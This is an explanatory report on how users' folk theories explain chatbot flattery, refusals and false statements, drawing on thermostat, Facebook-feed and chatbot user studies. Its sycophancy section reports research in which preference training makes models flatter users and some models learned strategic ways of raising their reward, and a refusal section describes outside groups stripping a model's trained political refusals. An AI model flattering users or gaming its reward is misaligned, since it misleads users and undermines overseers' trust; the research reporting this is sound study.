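# How users' folk theories of chatbot deception shape their prompting and trust

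## What a folk theory is, and why chatbots flatter, refuse and mislead

A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. Current chatbots run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to continue a passage piece by piece. They sometimes praise weak work, turn down harmless requests or state things that are false, and users look for reasons. One user decides the company wants to keep its customers happy. Another thinks the program looks everything up and sometimes finds a bad page. Researchers call such explanations folk theories and study them because people act on them. A user who expects flattery phrases a request differently from one who expects a frank opinion, and trusts the answer to a different degree.

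Much of the earlier research on folk theories concerns recommender systems, software that selects and ranks items for each user, as in a news feed or video suggestions. The idea of a folk theory is older than the web.

### Folk theories and the home thermostat

A folk theory is a user's informal explanation, true or not, of how a system works and why it behaves as it does. Kempton (1986), in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, explained that such theories are "folk" because a social group shares them and people learn them from daily experience or from each other, and "theories" because they use abstractions that apply to similar situations, allow predictions and guide behaviour. Experts have folk theories too. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, points out that "folk" describes the manner of explaining, and that a researcher can hold an informal account alongside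 a technical one.

A mental model is a user's internal picture of a system's parts and how they work, which the user relies on to predict what the system will do. Mental models overlap with folk theories, but a folk theory of a chatbot usually includes a reason for its behavior, such as a company's motive, while a mental model can cover only what happens when the user presses a button.

Kempton found two theories of the thermostat among Americans. According to the feedback theory, the thermostat switches the furnace on when the room is colder than the setting and off when it is warm enough, and the furnace always runs at the same rate. According to the valve theory, the dial controls how much heat flows, the way a tap controls water. The valve theory is false, while heating engineers regard the feedback theory as simplified but essentially correct.

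The interviews covered 30 Michigan households in general terms and then 12 people in more depth. Of those 12, two held the valve theory in full and at least three more held part of it. One man compared the dial to a car's accelerator. In a Welsh study of 38 homes, 62% of residents thought a cold house would warm up faster with the thermostat turned up full. Among 43 students in Massachusetts, between 24% and 46% would have turned the dial past the temperature they wanted. Kempton estimated from these small samples that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least part of the valve theory.

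People who followed the false theory often did the right thing. They turned the heat up in colder weather, which seems pointless under the feedback theory but helps in many houses, where draughts and uneven heating chill the outlying rooms. They set the dial high when they entered a cold house. The furnace worked no faster, but hotter air does make a person comfortable sooner, because walls, furniture and clothes are still cold when the air reaches its normal temperature. They also expected a lower setting to burn less fuel, and it does, because a cooler house loses less heat. One woman's husband held the correct theory but wrongly concluded from it that turning the heat down at night saved nothing, since the furnace would have to warm everything up again in the morning.

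The valve theory also had drawbacks. It encouraged constant adjustment, and anyone who forgot to turn the dial back down wasted fuel. It was hard to dislodge, too. The man who had compared the thermostat to an accelerator worked out a feedback theory during his interview to explain his parents' furnace, but seven months later he told Kempton he had forgotten it.

Kempton's evidence that the theories drive behaviour is weaker than his evidence that people hold them. His hourly records of thermostat settings came from 26 houses in New Jersey whose occupants he had not interviewed, and he noted that a family quarrel about the temperature could produce the same frequent changes. British researchers later looked for the same theories. *Case studies of mental models in home heat control* describes distinct and inaccurate models of heating systems. Some of these fit the feedback theory, but the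 match with other theories was ambiguous.

A folk theory of chatbots can last even when it works badly, because users may never find out that a date was false or that praise was undeserved. Someone who misjudges a thermostat, by contrast, soon feels too hot or too cold.

### Deception with or without intent

In this report, chatbot deception means any chatbot behaviour, intentional or not, that leaves a user with a false belief or that the user considers misleading. An invented book title counts even if the user never checks it. A refusal also counts if the user thinks the stated reason is a pretext, even if it was the real reason.

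Many scholars make intent part of the definition of deception. Natale (2024), in *Digital media and the banalization of deception*, prefers a broader definition that requires only that signals convey a false or misleading impression. The broader definition is more practical for chatbots because a researcher can check whether a reply misled someone, but can seldom observe whether anything inside the model amounted to an intention. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, treat flattery as a pattern in a model's output for the same reason.

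Researchers dispute whether language models have anything like motives. In *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*, Germani and Spitale (2026) argue that they have none. They reason that a sycophant flatters to gain an advantage and a language model has no notion of advantage, so "complacent" is the better word. Ye and colleagues cite experiments that complicate this view, in which models trained to win approval in simple exchanges went on to use more strategic ways of raising their reward. Those experiments do not show that models wish to please, but they make it harder to rule out strategic behavior altogether.

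Much of what misleads chatbot users is too ordinary to seem like lying. Natale (2021), in *Deceitful Media*, uses the term "banal deception" for this everyday, low-level misleading by technology, in which users take part. For example, people wish a voice assistant goodnight although they know that software does not sleep. They rarely think of this as deception, and they benefit from it because a device that talks like a person is easier to fit into a household. Users also imagine a character behind a bare voice or a line of text. Designers count on this and build on what they know of human psychology. Natale contrasts such cases with straightforward trickery and with the controversy over Google's 2018 Duplex demonstration, in which a program phoned a hair salon in a human-sounding voice and the employee took it for a person.

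Natale argues that deception forms a spectrum with fraud at one end, and that whether a given case is acceptable depends on its consequences. This is his response to the objection that a term this wide covers nearly all perception. Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026), in *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI*, apply the idea to chatbots, where they describe deception as produced jointly by the model's training and the user's projections. Their position paper has no new data, but it helps to separate banal deception from an LLM dark pattern, which is a manipulative or deceptive way of conversing, whether designed or emergent, that steers users to beliefs or acts they might not otherwise adopt.

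### Why chatbots flatter

A chatbot's behaviour has several sources, and the user sees only the combined result. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and on people's preferences. Its weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, stay fixed during ordinary use. The provider builds a product around the model. This usually includes a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the provider gives the model before the conversation and that the user does not normally see. Users can often save custom instructions too, which the chatbot applies to later conversations.

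Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, praise or side with the user when this is not warranted. Its best-understood cause is preference training, often called RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which trains a model towards replies that people, or a model of people's ratings, score higher. Raters see two replies to the same message and pick the better one. From many such choices developers fit a reward model, which gives each reply a number. The standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, ties the numbers to the choices:

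probability that reply A beats reply B = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

In an invented example, users state a mistaken opinion, and raters compare a reply that agrees with one that corrects the mistake. The raters prefer the agreeing reply in 60% of pairs. Solving the formula for the difference in reward gives ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in favour of agreement.

Training then makes high-reward replies more likely. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives an idealised account in which training multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(β × reward), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The number β sets how strongly training favours high-reward replies. Suppose that the model agreed with half of these users to begin with. If β is 1, the odds of agreement rise from 1:1 to 1.5:1, and the model agrees 60% of the time.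 If β is 5, the odds rise to 1.5⁵, or about 7.6:1, and it agrees 88% of the time, so a mild preference among raters has become a strong tendency in the model. If the model originally agreed only 1% of the time, a β of 5 would raise that to about 7%.

The example treats all agreeing replies as equally good, but real ratings vary. Shapira and colleagues show that a few replies rated much worse for agreeing can outweigh many rated slightly better, so they measured how often reward models favour agreement. For each question in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer, they generated 64 replies meant to endorse the mistake and 64 meant to correct it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. When they drew many replies and kept the top-scoring one, agreement became more common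 on those prompts and less common on the others. Preference training can therefore also make a model more likely to correct people. A commercial chatbot's own reward model may favour agreement more or less than these public ones do.

It is less certain why raters would reward agreement. Shapira and colleagues suggest that an agreeing reply feels more supportive, or that raters sometimes share the user's mistake. Germani and Spitale, who also discuss the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, argue that agreeable chatbots bring users back, and that a company can profit from this even if nobody there set out to flatter. They base this on incentives and offer no evidence from inside a company.

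The system prompt is another cause. A provider can use it to ask for a warm or blunt manner, and can change that request without retraining the model. Shapira and colleagues similarly obtained their agreeing and correcting replies by instructing the model.

Researchers disagree about what counts as flattery, or sycophancy. Of the 106 experts Ye and colleagues surveyed, 94.3% called sycophancy a significant problem in current systems. Most counted siding with a user's mistaken claim as sycophancy, and most counted open flattery, but they were divided over a warm tone or softened criticism. A user who complains that a gently worded review is flattery may therefore be using the word more broadly than many specialists would.

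### Why chatbots refuse

A refusal is a reply in which a chatbot declines to answer, either because a rule forbids it or because it lacks the knowledge. Developers train some rules into the model, in the same weights that hold its knowledge and skills. They can also add a separate filter that checks the user's message or the finished reply and blocks it if it breaks a rule.

Lin illustrates the difference with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. In the official app, filters on the company's servers interrupt or overwrite replies on subjects such as the Tiananmen protests of 1989. Removing the filters does not remove all the censorship, because training put some of it into the weights. Independent groups later reduced the political refusals by training the model further or editing its weights, and reported that it largely kept its other abilities. With a closed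 model, outsiders cannot tell whether a reply comes from the model or from a filter.

A chatbot may also decline because it doesn't know the answer. If nobody has published a person's birthday, the right reply is "I don't know", and rewording the question won't supply the date. A user who takes every refusal for censorship may keep rephrasing a question the chatbot cannot answer. More often, though, chatbots answer when they should decline.

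### Why chatbots state falsehoods

A hallucination is a false statement that a chatbot presents as fact. In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave a fuller version of their explanation in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*. They start with pretraining. A model that learns to predict text picks up regular patterns such as spelling very well, but birthdays follow no pattern. If a person's birthday appears once or never in the training text, the model has little basis for telling the true date from the 364 false ones, yet a date is still what normally comes next in the sentence. They prove that,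 under conditions which pretrained models roughly meet, the rate of false output is at least about twice the rate at which the model would err if it only had to sort valid statements from invalid ones. In a simplified setting, this means that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even when the text contains no errors. Models make few such errors about capital cities, which appear many times in the training text.

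Later training removes many such guesses, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks work against it. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right therefore averages 0.2 points by guessing and none by admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer scored −1, guessing would average 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points, and abstaining would be better.

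Two OpenAI models from 2025 show the effect. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o4-mini answered nearly everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, but it scored slightly lower on accuracy. Kalai and colleagues also had four leading models from 2025 answer each question twice and abstain if the answers conflicted. This safeguard reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have left it out. When the questions stated how the test would score errors and abstentions, the safeguard raised the score.

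Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI when they did this research, but their proofs and test results do not depend on that. Their further claim that such scores shape what companies train and release is plausible, but they infer it from incentives.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are avoidable, because a model can abstain. The two positions are compatible, since a model that cannot answer every question correctly can still decline to make things up.

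Users contribute to false answers when they leave key details out of their questions. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models (models that anyone can download), once in full and once without the name or thing the question was about. For example, "Geronimo" became "this chief" in a question about his tribe. The models asked for clarification or declined on 33.7% of the incomplete questions and answered the rest. Among the questions they answered, the error rate was 39.1% for complete questions and 52.0% for incomplete ones. Wrong answers contained words of doubt about as often in both cases, so the wording gave users little warning that the model had filled a gap.

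### Six misconceptions, each partly true

Lin collects six beliefs about language models that recur in public debate, research and official guidance. Each is based on something correct but goes too far.

| Common belief | What is true in it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| It is just autocomplete | Pretraining does teach a model to predict the next piece of text | Later training and tools change what the product can do |
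| It gives the average of the internet | The model learns which continuations are likely | Prompts and settings affect which answers come out, and blandness is often a product choice |
| It only repeats its training data | Models sometimes reproduce passages word for word | Most output recombines patterns from many sources |
| It remembers everything about me, or nothing | The weights stay fixed, and the model can use only a limited stretch of conversation | The product may store information and feed it back in later |
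| Preference training is a removable filter on a neutral core | Separate filters do exist | Training changes the same weights that hold knowledge and skills |
| It thinks like a person, or it understands nothing | Models perform many tasks without a humanlike mind | Skill at a task is no proof of beliefs or wishes |

The list comes from conceptual analysis, and Lin did not count how many users hold each belief. It is useful for judging theories that are partly right. For example, "It is just autocomplete" partly explains why chatbots make false statements, but not why they still guess after later training. The mathematical argument in the 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues applies to any model that fits the statistics of language closely enough, whether or not it works by predicting the next word.

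### From belief to prompt to reply

Users' beliefs also affect the replies they get. Germani and Spitale describe a loop that starts when someone who thinks climate change is exaggerated asks a chatbot to confirm it. The question implies the expected answer, the reply agrees, and its fluency makes the belief seem better supported than it is. The user then asks the next question with a firmer conviction. They inferred this loop from what is known about confirmation bias and agreeable models, and did not observe it in users.

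A belief about the chatbot itself can also seem to confirm itself. A user who thinks the chatbot hides its real opinion behind good manners might add "be brutally honest" to every request. The replies become harsher because she asked for harshness, but she concludes that the chatbot had been hiding its opinion. She has not tested whether the harsher criticism is more accurate. This is one reason why users' reports that a prompt "works" are weak evidence, and why controlled comparisons are needed to test whether it does.

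### Three questions to ask of a folk theory

The first question about any such theory is whether it is true, given the causes above. The second is whether acting on it gets the user better answers, and the third is whether it brings trust closer to reliability. Trust that rises and falls with the system's reliability on the task at hand is called calibrated trust. Experiments on the last two questions often report an effect size, written d or g, which is the difference between two group averages measured in standard deviations. A d of 0.5 means the averages are half a standard deviation apart.

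A folk theory's accuracy and its usefulness can differ. The valve theory of the thermostat is false but works fairly well. Tests by Sadi and colleagues partly support another folk theory, that a chatbot sounds unsure when it does not know, since the models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their correct ones. Acting on this belief helps a little, because hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, but a user who trusted every unhedged answer would still have been misled by 40.2% of them.

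## What studies of news feeds and recommendation systems found

Facebook's News Feed shows posts from a user's friends and from the pages the user follows. Software chooses and orders the posts, but in the early 2010s many users did not know this. Researchers studying how people explain such software therefore had to ask first whether people knew it existed.

### Who knew that Facebook filtered the feed

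Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015) interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, for *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*. The sample roughly matched the US population in gender, age, race and income, although about half worked or studied at the local university. According to Social Science Space, a website for social scientists, the interviews took place in 2013.

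Participants imagined that a friend, Sarah, had posted a story on Facebook that was open to all her friends, and said whether it would appear in their own feeds. Twenty-five of the 40 (62.5%) said it would. They thought that if they missed a post, it was because they had scrolled too fast or visited too rarely. The other 15 knew that Facebook left some posts out.

Most of these 15 had worked out for themselves that Facebook filtered their feed. Twelve had noticed that they saw some friends far more than others, and seven had reasoned that Facebook had too much content for anyone to read, so something had to be selecting what they saw. Only three had heard about the filter from other people or the news. The 15 opened Facebook an average of 27 times a day, compared with seven for the other participants. All of them posted stories and had tried the feed's settings. They also included all seven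 participants who managed a Facebook page or group and so could see how many people each post had reached. Years of membership and number of friends made no noticeable difference. Eslami and colleagues took this to mean that people discover a filter by tinkering with it, and seldom by just reading their feed. The cause could also run the other way, since people who already suspect a filter have a reason to look for its settings.

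Participants then used FeedVis, a program written by the researchers that listed everything their friends had posted in one column and what Facebook had shown them in another. Several people found they had misread their friends. Seven had assumed that friends who never appeared in the feed never posted. One thought a friend had closed her account over family troubles. The participant whose words became the paper's title had never seen a certain friend post anything and had concluded that they weren't close.

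That woman later gave up Facebook. It had filtered her feed without being open about it, and she wrote, "I felt like I was being lied to". Most reactions were milder. Nineteen participants, some of whom had known about the filter, were unhappy at first to see what they had missed. By the end of the study, 21 had come to appreciate the filter, often because the hidden posts were birthday greetings and other exchanges that did not concern them.

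Two to six months later, 30 of the 40 participants answered a follow-up email. Twenty-four were at least as satisfied with the feed as before, and six were less satisfied, some because they now worried about missing posts and trusted the feed less. The study had no control group, and ten people did not reply, so the follow-up cannot show that learning about the filter caused these changes.

### Ten theories of one feed

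Also in 2015, Emilee Rader and Rebecca Gray analysed Facebook users' written answers to a survey question about whether the feed shows every post by their friends. They found six kinds of belief, which Alvarado, Heuer and colleagues (2020) list in *Middle-Aged Video Consumers' Beliefs About Algorithmic Recommendations on YouTube*. Some people believed that the feed left nothing out. Some thought that posts were missing because friends had restricted who could see them. Others thought that the feed would not match their preferences unless they stepped in, blamed it for particular posts they had missed, or inferred a hidden rule from patterns that surprised them. A last group speculated openly about an algorithm. People with either of the first two beliefs do not hold software responsible for a missing post, and someone with the second might blame a friend for Facebook's choice.

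*First I “like” it, then I hide it*, which Eslami published in 2016 with many of the same colleagues, describes ten folk theories from interviews with 40 Facebook users. These are probably the same 40 people who took part in the 2015 study, because that paper left its participants' theories for later. The two papers should therefore not count as independent evidence. Quartz's *Facebook’s news feed algorithm is so mysterious, users are developing “folk theories”* lists all ten theories with quotations from users.

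| Theory | What users believed |
|---|---|
| Personal engagement | The more you interact with a friend, the more of that friend's posts you see |
| Global popularity | Posts with many likes and comments reach more people |
| Format | Plain text reaches more people than photos or videos do |
| Narcissus | You see more from people who belong to the same groups as you |
| Original content | A photo you upload yourself travels further than one you share from another page |
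| Control panel | Your settings, and the posts you have hidden, decide what you see |
| Loud and quiet friends | Friends who post constantly fill up the feed |
| Eye of Providence | Facebook sees everything and can tell, for instance, what your politics are |
| Fresh blood | New friends get extra prominence |
| Randomness | Facebook picks a random share of each friend's posts |

According to Eslami and colleagues, Facebook's software weighed close to 100,000 factors at the time, so each folk theory could describe at most a small part of it.

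The researchers also gave participants tasks such as getting a cousin's story to appear in the feed. People used only the personal engagement and control panel theories for this, and eight of the 40 could not think of a way to do it. Users could not act on many of the other theories, because a user cannot make a cousin's post popular, and the theories about format and original content concern how widely a user's own posts spread. Quartz reports that one frustrated woman told the interviewer, "If they told me what to do, I would do it!"

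Some of the interviews used a version of the feed with "seams", visible hints that disclosed part of what the software was doing. People who saw the seams quickly came up with theories about the software and made plans based on them, though theories formed in minutes can be wrong.

### Where the theories come from

In *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds*, DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues (2018) interviewed 28 people aged 19 to 25 at a university in the American Midwest. Each participant talked about the platform they posted to most, which was Facebook, Instagram or Twitter. The interviewer made a card for each factor that the participant thought might decide who saw a post, then asked the participant to arrange the cards to show how the platform worked. The interviewer then offered more cards with factors from earlier studies, which the participant could add or leave out.

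The most common source of theories was the platform itself. Of the 28 participants, 89% drew on what they saw there or noticed was missing. An exchange student from Singapore decided that location did not affect ranking on Instagram, because posts by people nearby got no priority over posts from home. Another participant saw a button for hiding similar content and concluded that the feed must sort posts by their content. Half of the participants combined such observations with what they had heard from friends, partners or the media. One had suspected since high school that likes and comments mattered, and felt sure of it when a boyfriend, who had read it on Reddit, said the same. Participants also reasoned from what the company stood to gain. For example, one assumed that Instagram favours celebrities because it earns money from them.

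People who relied only on the platform all scored above the group's average on a measure of web skills, and people who relied only on outside sources all scored below it. Of the 28 people, 25 used the platform in some way, so the second finding is fragile because it is based on about three people.

DeVito and colleagues judged 17 of the 28 theories to be changeable and eight to be rigid, and could not tell for the other three. One participant, who claimed to understand 10 to 20 percent of Facebook's feed, tripled the number of factors when given the extra cards. Another rejected every new card and trusted personal observation. People with rigid theories tended to have built them from their own experience of the platform, with little input from anyone else. However, adding a card during an interview takes little effort, and a single session cannot show whether the change lasts. In Kempton's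 thermostat study, one man worked out a better theory while talking but had forgotten it seven months later.

A folk theory that works now may later stop working. DeVito (2021) points out that platforms keep changing how they distribute content and give users few signs of when or what they have changed.

### Anger at a rumour

In February 2016, BuzzFeed News reported that Twitter was about to drop its chronological timeline and let an algorithm sort tweets by relevance. The change it described did not happen, but the report set off days of protest under the hashtag #RIPTwitter. For *Algorithms ruin everything*, DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz (2017) collected 102,827 English-language tweets from about 71,000 accounts. They and their assistants classified 10,050 of these by hand and trained software to classify the rest. Of the tweets classified by hand, 68% were negative and fewer than 1% were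 positive.

Only 23% of the hand-coded tweets expressed a theory of what the algorithm would do. About seven in ten of these theories were abstract, meaning the writer treated the algorithm as an outside force that would spoil the timeline or turn Twitter into Facebook. The rest were operational, meaning the writer named a basis for choosing tweets, such as popularity, relevance to the reader or whatever Twitter wanted people to see.

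More specific theories tended to go with more specific complaints. People with an operational theory were more likely than chance would predict to name something they would lose, such as live updates on sports. People who were simply furious usually had a vague theory or none. DeVito and colleagues suggest that folk theories shape how users react to a change, but they accept that users who already object to a change may invent a theory to justify the objection. The way the researchers sorted the tweets may also explain part of the link. Someone who accuses Twitter of a cash grab almost has to assume that the new timeline will show what suits Twitter, yet the researchers counted the complaint and the theory as separate observations.

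The theories in the tweets were also much vaguer than the ones Facebook users had given in interviews. DeVito and colleagues suggest this is because people think up a mechanism on the spot when an interviewer asks how a system works, whereas a tweet may be closer to the theory they already hold. Another likely reason is that tweets were limited to 140 characters.

### What people did, and whether it worked

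Of the 30 people who answered the follow-up email from Eslami and colleagues, 21 said they had begun to manipulate what they saw on Facebook. Thirteen had started using the feed's settings, mostly to sort posts by date. Ten had changed how they interacted with friends on the site. Some liked fewer posts because each like would affect later feeds, some liked more posts so that a friend would keep appearing, and a few visited a friend's page to bring that person back into the feed. Participants who had known about the filter all along described similar tricks. One ignored certain people to stop seeing them, and others commented on their own posts to spread them further.

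Users sometimes acted on theories that were wrong. Eslami and colleagues cite earlier research on users who blocked new mothers for posting too many baby pictures. The pictures filled the feed because other people liked them, not because the mothers posted unusually many. Some teenagers added brand names to their posts because they believed Facebook ranked posts with commercial words higher.

It is hard to say how often these tactics worked, because the evidence from the Facebook follow-up consists of users' own reports. The same is true of a success story in the 2018 interviews by DeVito and colleagues. A student who had moved from India to the United States wanted to share photos of life there with friends at home, but the photos got little attention. While searching Instagram for a soccer tournament, the student noticed that the results seemed to depend on hashtags, began adding them to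 every post, and then heard from more of the people the photos were meant for. DeVito and colleagues call such a theory "good enough" because it serves the user's purpose whether or not it is correct. But the student never compared similar photos with and without hashtags, and the audience might have grown anyway.

The evidence of an effect is better where many people act together. For *Let's Influence Algorithms Together* (2025), Xiao, Zheng and colleagues observed 43 leading members of 12 Chinese fan clubs over two years, from 2021 to 2023, and interviewed 15 ordinary fans. The leaders, each of whom helped run a club with more than 100,000 followers, formed theories about how a platform ranked content, then told other fans what to do. Fans pushed topics up the trending list or repeatedly played an idol's songs on mute. After repeated campaigns of this kind, the Chinese platform Weibo moved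 entertainment into a separate trending list in December 2020, and the South Korean music service Melon stopped counting muted plays in 2023.

The two companies are unlikely to have changed their rankings if the campaigns had made no difference. But Xiao and colleagues relied on observation and interviews, which cannot show how high a song would have climbed without the fans or which of their tactics mattered.

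### How much an interview can establish

Interviews are good for finding out what kinds of belief exist, even when only one person mentions a belief. A survey that offered only the researchers' own list of explanations might have missed the belief that Facebook picks posts at random. Interviews also show how someone gets from an observation to a theory, as with the button for hiding similar posts.

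These studies are poor at showing how common a belief is. The 40 people in the first Facebook study were not a random sample, and even if they had been, the margin of error on the 62.5% who did not know about the filter would be about 15 percentage points either way. Alvarado and colleagues cite a study by Hamilton and colleagues in which fewer than a quarter of regular Facebook users knew about the filter, compared with 37.5% in the first study. Awareness also changes over time and differs between platforms. Alvarado and colleagues themselves interviewed 18 YouTube viewers aged 37 to 60 in Belgium, Costa Rica and Germany, none of whom had formal training in computing. The viewers generally knew that an algorithm recommended videos to them but had a limited grasp of how. They attributed the recommendations to themselves, other users, the algorithm and the company.

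Large surveys give a better estimate of how common a view is. Pew Research Center's *Many Facebook users don’t understand how the site’s news feed works* reports that around half of adult US Facebook users say they do not understand why the feed includes some posts and leaves out others, with older users especially likely to say so. Sarah's story concerned a different question, because a person can know that a filter exists without knowing how it works. French and Hancock (2017), in *What's the Folk Theory?*, used metaphors to study the theories themselves. They first asked 3,375 people how they pictured the Facebook feed or Twitter. They then surveyed 1,547 people and grouped the metaphors into a few underlying theories using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding answers that go together. They repeated the analysis with another 1,597 people. This approach can handle thousands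 of respondents, but researchers learn less from a metaphor than from an interview about what a person would do.

Interviews and one-off surveys cannot show that a folk theory causes people to act a certain way or to trust a system more. Showing this requires comparing groups that differ only in what they have learned, as in experiments on explaining an algorithm to its users. It is also hard to check whether folk theories are accurate. Alvarado and colleagues did not try to judge whether viewers' beliefs about YouTube were correct, because the company has published too little about its system to check them against.

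### From feeds to chatbots

None of these people were explaining a chatbot, so any lesson for chatbots depends on how alike the two kinds of system are. In some ways they are very alike, since users of both see the output while the company keeps most of the workings private and can change them without notice. Chatbot users are therefore also likely to build most of their theories from their own experience, guess at the company's motives, and sometimes blame the wrong party. A user might blame censorship for a refusal when the model lacks the knowledge, much as Facebook users blamed a friend's coldness for a missing post.

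People may also treat a chatbot as a character, since they do this even with software they can't talk to. Alvarado and colleagues describe research in which YouTube creators pictured the algorithm as an agent who finds them work, a gatekeeper they could try to bribe, or a drug dealer who keeps viewers hooked. In a study of Spotify, some users thought of its music recommender as a social being that watched them, while others saw it as a machine they were training.

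The finding that most Facebook users did not know about the filter is less likely to apply to chatbots, because people who open a chatbot generally know that a program is answering. They may well not know about the system prompt, preference training or separate filters, so they can still misjudge why it answered as it did. Facebook users who learned about the filter worried about what they were missing, whereas chatbot users also have to worry about whether the answer is true.

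Unlike the News Feed, a chatbot can also answer questions about itself. A user can ask why it praised an essay and get a fluent reply, but the model produces that reply in the same way as any other, so it can be made up. In the feed studies, people got their theories by watching the platform or listening to others. A chatbot's account of itself comes from the platform but sounds like advice from someone who knows, and a user can adopt it without noticing any pattern in the chatbot's behavior.

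Comparison is harder with a chatbot than with a news feed. Most of the Facebook users who discovered the filter did so by noticing that some friends appeared more than others, and a few checked the feed against friends' own pages. Someone whose essay gets high praise from a chatbot cannot make that kind of comparison, because they do not see what it told everyone else. There is also no shared ranking to push up, so the fans' campaigns have no close equivalent. Experienced users might still spread theories as the fans did, by telling others what to type, but each borrowed prompt would affect only the replies to the person who used it.

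Chatbot users can experiment much more easily than news feed users. A Facebook user who stops liking someone's posts has to wait for the feed to shift, while a chatbot user can reword a request and see a new reply within seconds. But replies also vary by chance, so one changed answer does not show that the new wording caused the change. To find out whether "be honest" makes feedback more accurate, a user would have to try the request several times with and without those words, on work whose quality they already know.

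## How chatbot users build their theories: focus groups and interviews

For *Into the black box*, Li, Kim and Lou (2026) analysed focus groups in which laypeople discussed how chatbots such as ChatGPT work. Participants had built their theories by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", by drawing conclusions from their own use of chatbots, and by comparing chatbots with familiar objects. The theories covered where a chatbot's knowledge comes from, how it produces answers, what characteristics it has, and what users can expect of it. Li and colleagues conclude that these theories shape the strategies people develop for dealing with chatbots.

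News feed users also learned mostly from using the product. Chatbot users have more technical terms to interpret, and these can mislead them. "Machine learning", for example, may suggest a program that learns from every conversation, as a person would. A student in another study thought Microsoft's chatbot could "self-teach itself" which answers were popular from other users' ratings. Companies can use such ratings in later training, but a model's weights stay fixed while people are using it.

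### What 20 students typed, and why

That student took part in a study by Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, which links particular beliefs to particular ways of writing a prompt. The researchers watched 20 students at King's College London use Copilot, the Microsoft chatbot built into the Edge browser. The students' average age was 25, and 17 were women. All had used other chatbots or voice assistants, but none had used Copilot.

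Each student looked up the health benefits and drawbacks of a cooking ingredient, then planned a weekend city trip that included a museum visit and a restaurant. They thought aloud as they worked, and the interviewer did not answer questions about how Copilot worked. Copilot ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, so its mistakes were those of an old model. The students' reasoning probably depends less on the model's age.

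| What students did | What they believed |
|---|---|
| Described the request in as much detail as possible | A more detailed prompt produces a more detailed answer |
| Started with a broad question, then refined it | A more detailed prompt produces a more detailed answer |
| Split the task into several short prompts | Copilot misses details in longer prompts |
| Kept the prompt direct and concise | Copilot misses details in longer prompts |
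| Asked as they would ask a person | Copilot responds like a person |

Almost every student had a strategy, but no strategy dominated, and some contradicted each other. If Copilot recommends a steakhouse to a vegetarian, for example, a student who thinks detail helps will make the next prompt longer, while one who thinks details get lost in long prompts will make it shorter. Each may be right some of the time. Seymour and colleagues did not compare the strategies' results, which would take a controlled test.

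The students found their strategies mainly by trial and error, and some picked them up from friends or social media. One had searched online for prompts many times and learned to tell ChatGPT to assume it was an expert before asking it to read a paper. No student mentioned using the guidance that chatbot companies publish. None of them asked Copilot how it produced its answers, although it was open in front of them, so they were not exposed to the misleading explanations a chatbot can invent when users ask how it works.

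When Copilot failed to find what they wanted, the students often blamed themselves, thinking that a more specific or careful prompt would have worked. Some universities teach this attitude. *The art of communicating with machines*, a page from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, describes a poor answer as a reminder to explain things more clearly. The advice is partly sound, since a missing detail does lead to more errors, but the models that Sadi and colleagues tested also got many questions wrong that had no details missing, so a user who always blames the prompt will not learn where the chatbot is weak.

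Many of the students also expected a reworded question to bring a different answer, and the same question to bring the same answer later, as long as Copilot's sources had not changed. Someone who doesn't know that replies vary by chance has no reason to repeat a prompt before rewording it. A few students thought chance played a part, including one who saw Copilot recommend a coffee shop in the middle of Belgium and called it random.

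### "It searches, then it summarises"

The students most often pictured Copilot as a search engine that searches for the prompt and summarises what it finds. This was close to the truth, because Copilot searched Bing, Microsoft's search engine, and the model used the results to write its answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation.

Copilot's interface suggested that it worked this way, showing messages such as "searching for vegetarian restaurants near Soho" before an answer appeared. The study itself may have strengthened the impression. The interviewer introduced Copilot by asking it for the day's weather, which showed that it had up-to-date information, and took some of the later questions from earlier research on web search. Students who were asked why Copilot chose certain links may have thought of Google partly because of the question.

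Some users pictured chatbots as search engines even when the chatbots did not search the web. For *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, Zhang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 19 users, most of whom used ChatGPT, and asked them to draw how it worked. Eight described a "super searcher" that looks up keywords on the internet or in a database and combines the results. Seven of the eight used ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, which did not search the web, and the eighth used Bing Chat, which did. Another four participants had only a vague idea of what happened between question and answer, and one of them called it a kind of magic. Six participants, all with technical backgrounds, knew that a single trained model produces the answer word by word.

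In *How does AI chat change search behaviors?* (2023), participants could use an AI chat alongside ordinary web search. Several guessed that the chat had built its answers from the search results, and most were wrong or only partly right. People probably find it easy to compare a chat to a search engine because they already use one to get answers to typed questions.

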